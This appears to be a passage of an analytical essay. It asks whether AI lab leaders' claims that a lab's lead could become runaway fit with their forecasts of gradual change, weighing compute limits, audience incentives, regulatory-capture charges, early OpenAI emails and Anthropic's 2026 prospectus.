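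A few months later, he found a more serious mistake in his own argument. He had assumed that a lead of a given number of months would survive as progress sped up. Suppose the leader has 1,000 secret ideas and the rest of the world finds 1,000 a year, so the leader is a year ahead. If the world starts finding 10,000 a year, the same secrets put the leader only about five weeks ahead. The leader has to collect secrets ten times as fast to stay a year ahead.

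A lab that does all its own research, and accelerates as much as everyone else, will do that automatically, but a lab that mostly uses ideas available to everyone won't. This correction makes a slow route to dominance much less likely when many groups share in the progress. It doesn't rule out that route when one company does a large part of the research itself, and he thought about 30 per cent of the important research would probably be enough. Where compute is the bottleneck, a company might do that much by owning about 30 per cent of the compute that labs use for research.

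### Which claims compute can reconcile

Compute limits and self-improvement can't both be strong explanations for a lab's lead, because the more tightly compute limits research, the less a lab gains from having millions of AI researchers. A leader who says that self-improvement will put his lab too far ahead for rivals to catch up, and that scarce compute will keep AI's progress gradual, is relying on two assumptions that weaken each other.

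The compute explanation works best for Anthropic's 2023 prediction, if "anyone" meant companies outside the leading group. A few labs with most of the chips could stay ahead of the others for years without an intelligence explosion. The explanation also fits Amodei's 2024 essay, in which a coalition of democracies would stay ahead by denying its adversaries chips. Compute limits give less support to the reason he added in January 2025, that AI would help build smarter AI.

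Amodei's 2026 description of a "gradually growing" advantage in a soft takeoff is also reasonably consistent with compute limits. He attributed the advantage to better coding models. Under compute limits, that advantage could grow for a while and would then level off. After that, Anthropic would need revenue and chips to keep extending its lead.

Altman's 2023 case for a slow takeoff after the first AGI depended on there being little spare compute (a small "compute overhang"). Yet he also expected the final stages to be quick. A chip shortage makes a slow takeoff more likely, but it also makes quick final stages less likely unless AI has by then become much better at building chips and data centres.

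The explanation fails for Hassabis's warning that a lead of a few days could become a chasm. Suppose capability doubles every four months and unlimited AI labour can at most double the speed of research. Capability would then double every two months, and a three-day lead would make the leader about 3.5 per cent more capable than its nearest rival. If research sped up 32-fold, capability would double about every four days, but the leader would still be only about 1.7 times as capable as the rival. A chasm would require AI labour to replace compute more easily than in either case, at least for a time.

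If compute doesn't limit a lab's progress, both claims can be true only if something outside the lab slows AI's impact. Hassabis named factories and robots, which he said would take "another decade plus" to change. Gradual impact would also require limits outside the lab in the third future described by Anthropic's Favaro and Clark, in which AI designs its own successors. Altman's 2026 forecasts of a faster takeoff and a slower transition depend on customers' habits.

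A shortage of chips could slow AI's spread, since chips being used for research can't serve hospitals at the same time. But if software became ten times as efficient, the same chips could serve ten times as many hospitals. The shortage would therefore ease fastest when a lab was pulling ahead of its rivals.

Cunningham and colleagues describe another way a lab could accelerate while the economy doesn't. AI may improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making algorithms more efficient, and much more slowly at the messier work that most businesses pay for. A lab could then have a huge lead in AI research but few products useful to a hospital. The same unevenness might also stop the lead from growing because, by Amdahl's law, the parts of AI research that the lab couldn't speed up would limit the overall pace.

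## Whether audience and incentive explain the difference

Compute limits reconcile only some of the lab leaders' claims. Many critics prefer the simpler explanation that the leaders tell each audience whatever benefits their companies. Investors will pay more for shares in a company they think nobody can catch, and officials may hold back foreign rivals if they think a lead in AI could last. The public and regulators will be calmer if they expect slow change.

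If audience and incentive explain the difference, leaders should claim lasting leads mostly to people who can give them money or favourable policy, and predict gradual change mostly to people who might otherwise be alarmed. They should seldom make both claims in one place, where a reader could compare them. These predictions could turn out to be wrong. A looser version of this explanation, in which every warning is advertising and every reassurance is lobbying, could not be tested because it would fit anything a leader said.

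### The statements by audience

| Date | Speaker | Main audience | On leads | On pace | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Altman, essay | General public | A regime might gain a decisive lead | A slow takeoff would be safer | Trust while OpenAI kept releasing models |
| Spring 2023 | Anthropic, pitch deck | Investors | Nobody may catch the leaders of 2025 and 2026 | AI could begin to automate much of the economy | Billions in funding |
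| October 2024 | Amodei, essay | General public | Democracies might make a temporary lead durable | Science will take years, not days | Goodwill and support for chip controls |
| January 2025 | Amodei, essay | Public and US officials | An American lead might become durable | Science could advance extremely fast | Tighter limits on Chinese rivals |
| June 2025 | Hassabis, interview | Magazine readers | A few days' lead might become a chasm | Change will probably be incremental | Reassurance |
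| June 2025 | Altman, essay | General public | None about a single lab | Takeoff has started but happens bit by bit | Excitement without alarm |
| February 2026 | Amodei, podcast | Technical listeners | An advantage is gradually growing | Takeoff will be soft | Interest from investors and recruits |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, paper | Public and policymakers | A lab that ignored a pause could inherit the lead | AI may soon build AI, but daily life will change more slowly | Publicity before a share sale |
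| August 2026 | Altman, podcast | Podcast listeners | None about a single lab | Businesses are changing more slowly than he expected | Patience with missed forecasts |
| October 2026 | Anthropic, prospectus | Investors | The best models may become more alike | AI may improve faster than safety work | Money from the sale and protection from lawsuits |

Six of these ten statements describe a lead that might last, grow or become decisive. In four of the six, the speaker also predicted or recommended gradual change to the same audience. This is strong evidence against the prediction that leaders make the two claims to different audiences.

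The other two are the pitch deck and the essay on chip controls, the statements most clearly aimed at raising money or influencing policy, as we would expect if incentives explained the difference. But ten statements, chosen because they seemed to conflict, are a poor sample of everything the leaders have said. The press also quoted only parts of the deck, and the rest might have contained caveats. The audiences overlap too, since fund managers and regulators can both read a public essay.

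### Chips and timing

Amodei published his essay on chip controls in January 2025, while DeepSeek's success was alarming American investors. According to 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'*, he argued that China might use powerful AI to take a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything". He thought China could direct more talent and money to military uses even if the two countries had equally good AI. 404 Media objected that American AI companies were already doing military work, and that people had choices other than American or Chinese domination.

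Anthropic has a clear motive to support keeping chips from China, because it doesn't sell chips, so the restrictions would cost it little directly and would hold back DeepSeek. But Amodei didn't invent the argument in response to the DeepSeek scare. Three months earlier, in October 2024, he had already called for a coalition of democracies to deny its adversaries chips. He also said he expected several American companies to have enough money and chips to build powerful AI, which he would have had little reason to include if he was trying to persuade anyone that Anthropic would be alone at the top.

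Critics have also pointed to the timing of Anthropic's June 2026 paper asking for the option of a coordinated pause. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, the first formal step towards selling shares to the public. It published the paper three days later. However, Axios had reported in early May that the company was seeing "early signs" of AI speeding up its own development, and Amodei had written about the same feedback loop in January. Anthropic might have chosen the week with investors in mind, but it had been making the argument for months.

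Anthropic would pause only if its rivals did, and this condition is better evidence of self-interest than the date. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, thought an agreement to pause was unlikely with three of the main labs preparing to sell shares. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone".

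A company would make an offer like this if it wanted credit for caution without giving anything up, or if it sincerely believed that pausing alone would hand the lead to someone less careful. Anthropic's actions in November fit the sincere explanation slightly better, since it delayed its own work on new models without waiting for its rivals to agree. Those delays did set it back, though only a little compared with a pause.

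### Charges of hype

According to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by describing how dangerous they are. Quartz similarly called Amodei's January essay a "positioning statement" with "marketing-grade" timing, because Anthropic had updated Claude the same day. The timing means little, since AI companies update their products so often that almost any essay will come out close to an update.

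Quartz's more serious complaint was that Amodei makes money from the trap he describes, in which AI is too valuable for anyone to slow down. He would probably accept that description, and it raises a fair question about his conduct. But if the trap is real, he would be in it whether or not he wrote the essay.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks Anthropic's evidence is weaker than its readers suppose. In *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, he argues that the company has shown that AI is a useful coding tool and very good at some kinds of optimisation, but that reaching AGI will take new ideas. He still says the argument for slowing down deserves consideration. His objection doesn't depend on anyone at Anthropic being dishonest, and he partly agrees with the company's paper, in which Anthropic called recursive self-improvement "not inevitable" and said it hadn't happened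 yet.

Anthropic said it published to "socialize the concept", according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Amodei had addressed the suspicion of propaganda in his 2024 essay, writing that it was bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", a finance phrase for promoting your own investments. He gave this as one reason he usually talked about AI's risks more than its benefits. But if warnings also sell AI, as the doom-marketing charge implies, talking about risks can also be a way of talking your book.

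### Charges of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of pursuing a "regulatory capture agenda" meant to slow its rivals. Anthropic rejects this. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the same accusation against Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in October 2023. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. LeCun had an interest of his own, because Meta was giving away its models and strict rules might have stopped it.

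A company can benefit from a rule that it has to obey. Suppose compliance costs every developer $50 million a year. That would be about 0.1 per cent of the $47 billion in annualised revenue that Anthropic reported in May 2026, but 10 per cent of the revenue of a rival that earned $500 million. The larger company might well support such a rule because it would hurt the smaller one.

Amodei replied in October 2025 that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the company had supported exempting businesses with less than $500 million in annual revenue from SB 53, California's AI safety law. In the example, that exemption would remove most of the harm to small rivals. It wouldn't help a company just above the threshold, but it is hard to reconcile with a plan to drive out newcomers.

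Anthropic's proposals also differ in whom they would burden. Chip controls burden foreign competitors, so they best fit the charge of self-interest. Disclosure laws burden every company they cover, but large ones proportionally less. The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei proposed in November would mainly burden companies with the most powerful models, including his own. He would have little reason to propose it only to protect Anthropic's position, unless he expected Anthropic to lose ground without it.

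Warnings about powerful AI can harm the company that issues them in ways unrelated to its rivals. A chief executive who tells a government that whoever leads in AI might dominate the world gives it a reason to take over his company. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists possible nationalisation among the political risks Anthropic faces. It also describes the company's dispute with the Pentagon, which began after Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic has warned that the dispute could drive away other customers.

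The Pentagon dispute makes it less likely that Anthropic tells officials whatever they want to hear, but it doesn't directly test the incentive explanation because it isn't about runaway leads.

### What the founders of OpenAI wrote in private

Leaders have raised the idea of a runaway lead in private messages, which suggests they didn't invent it for investors. In September 2017, while OpenAI's founders were arguing over who would control a planned for-profit company, Ilya Sutskever emailed Elon Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman. He wrote that OpenAI's goal included avoiding an "AGI dictatorship", that Musk was afraid Hassabis might create one, and that he and Brockman shared this fear. He also warned that the structure under discussion could end with Musk in "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made the emails public in 2024.

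The fear only makes sense if one developer could get very far ahead of the others, or use its lead to stop them. So some of OpenAI's founders took the possibility of a runaway lead seriously years before they had a product to sell.

Sutskever and Brockman had an incentive to stress the danger of a dictatorship, even in a private email. They were negotiating with Musk, OpenAI's main source of money, and this danger was their best argument for limiting his power, which they wanted to do.

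The 2017 emails described the heads of AI labs as possible dictators, whereas in his public 2023 essay, Altman warned about an autocratic regime. Different people wrote them, six years apart, but the change suits OpenAI, because readers who worry about a foreign regime won't necessarily worry about OpenAI. However, Altman has since warned publicly about one company having too much power.

An older email is better evidence that OpenAI's founders thought about their audience. In January 2016, Sutskever told Musk that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. One danger he discussed was that an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware could use published research to set off a hard takeoff. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for a while "for recruitment purposes". The exchange, which OpenAI published in 2024, shows a founder deciding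 what to share partly by how it would affect hiring, though it concerns openness rather than leads or pace.

### What Anthropic told shareholders

Anthropic had to describe its competitive position in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (October 2026), the prospectus that American law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. People who buy shares in such an offering can sue the company over a seriously misleading statement or omission without proving that it meant to deceive them. Investors who saw the 2023 deck would generally have had to prove intent.

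Anthropic now warns that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow" and that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less cautious competitors, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic is also vulnerable because it rents computing power from competitors such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which could give their own products better prices or better access to chips.

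Anthropic also disclosed that more than 80 per cent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Customers may be switching to each new Claude as soon as it appears. If they would switch as quickly to a better model from another company, a company that fell six months behind could lose most of its sales, and a lead would be worth much less than the deck implied.

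Anthropic told investors in 2023 that the leading labs might be impossible to catch, but told investors in 2026 that the best models might become more alike. A simple incentive explanation doesn't predict nearly opposite claims to the same audience.

The change has several possible explanations. Anthropic had watched companies take turns having the best model for three years and may have learned from it. It also needed money less urgently. In 2023 it was trying to raise $300 million, while Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* points out that it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments by the end of June 2026. And the risk section of a prospectus is always gloomy, because a company gets into more trouble for leaving out a risk than for listing one that never materialises. In *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University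 of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Anthropic could therefore have warned that rivals might catch up while privately thinking it unlikely.

Self-improvement also has a different role in the prospectus. On Zvi's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to close the self-improvement loop, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Anthropic therefore told investors that it needs self-improvement to keep up, but didn't promise that this would put it out of its rivals' reach. In an amended filing, Anthropic said it might soon reach its own threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress", according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. But it didn't currently expect to be able to let Claude design its successors safely without meaningful human oversight. If both statements are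 right, the company may be unable to carry out its full plan without doing something it considers unsafe.

Anthropic appears to have softened its language about AI's dangers when addressing shareholders. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Anthropic's prospectus warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan thinks the prospectus may contain the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company going public. Zvi thinks Anthropic played the danger down a lot, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. Both can be right, because the warning can be extraordinary for a prospectus and still be mild compared with Amodei's estimate.

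The contracts in Anthropic's prospectus are roughly what one would expect from a company that believes its own forecast of fast but not instant adoption. They are enormous, but they don't require AI to transform the whole economy by 2030. Zvi quotes a Wall Street Journal estimate that Anthropic owes about $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, or $45 billion to $64 billion a year on average. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $67 billion a year at that rate. Anthropic could cover the average bill if its sales held steady, though it would have little left for anything else. The early bills may be well above the average. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* describes one agreement, with SpaceXAI, that will cost about $37 billion a year once all the capacity is available.

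OpenAI has no comparable prospectus. It plans to delay its share sale until 2027 to see how the market receives Anthropic's, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Google DeepMind doesn't sell shares of its own, and its parent company's filings must also cover businesses such as advertising and phones.

### Deceit, emphasis, belief and changes of mind

Critics who say leaders are "just saying that" may mean any of four things. A leader might not believe what he says. He might believe both claims and tell each audience the one it would rather hear. He might sincerely believe a claim because it is convenient. Or he might have changed his mind. Each explanation would need different evidence and has different implications for how far to trust him.

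| Explanation | What the leader believes | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Deceit | Something other than what he says | Private forecasts that contradict his public ones from the same time |
| Selective emphasis | Both claims | Private forecasts that include both, while his public ones leave out whichever is unwelcome |
| Motivated belief | What he says, partly because it pays | Private forecasts that match his public ones but keep turning out wrong in his company's favour |
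| Change of mind | What he says now | A new claim made to every audience after new evidence, even where it is costly |

None of the documents here shows deceit about leads or the pace of change. Proving deceit would require something like an internal Anthropic forecast from early 2023 that OpenAI and Google would easily keep up. Nobody has published such a document, though a lawsuit might eventually make one public, as happened with OpenAI's emails.

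Selective emphasis has better support. The clearest example is the contrast between Anthropic's mild wording in the prospectus and Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 per cent. The chip-control essay may be another, since Amodei had written at length about the limits of intelligence three months earlier but said much less about them when arguing that an American lead could last. But every short piece leaves things out, so a single omission is weak evidence. A pattern would be more convincing, such as ten investor presentations that all left out the limits and ten public talks that all included them.

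Motivated belief is harder to detect because the believer is sincere. In *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, White quotes an essay arguing that Anthropic really believes that it alone takes superintelligence seriously enough, and that this belief "excuses decision after decision". If so, reading Anthropic's private emails wouldn't help much, because they would express the same belief.

A record of forecasts might help show whether they are biased. Suppose Amodei had written down ten predictions about how quickly AI would speed up Anthropic's research, each as likely to be too high as too low. If the errors were independent, the chance that all ten would be too high is about one in a thousand. In practice they wouldn't be independent, because one mistaken assumption about scaling could affect every prediction. Showing a bias would therefore take many more predictions on different subjects.

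Amodei's growing alarm about AI self-improvement looks most like a real change of mind. It followed a lot of new evidence from inside his company, and he told the public, Congress and prospective shareholders roughly the same thing. Some of what he now asks for would slow his own company down. Altman's shift towards expecting a faster takeoff could also be honest, but it is harder to judge because he hasn't said in much detail what persuaded him.

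Hassabis needs none of these explanations. He gave both ideas to the same interviewer, so he wasn't keeping either from anybody.

These explanations can all be true at once. A leader might change his mind for good reasons, become a little too sure of the new view because it helps his company, and then stress the part his audience will like.

A motive for making a claim weakens the claim as evidence but doesn't show that it is false. Amodei would have the same interest in chip controls whether an American lead could last for decades or would disappear in six months. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that self-improvement is close, and a lab then warns that it is. If the lab would give that warning 90 per cent of the time when it was true and 10 per cent of the time when it was false, she should raise her estimate to 69 per cent. If the warning is also good for business,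 so that the lab would give it 60 per cent of the time even when it was false, she should raise her estimate only to 27 per cent. She has no reason to go below 20 per cent as long as the lab is more likely to give the warning when it is true than when it is false.
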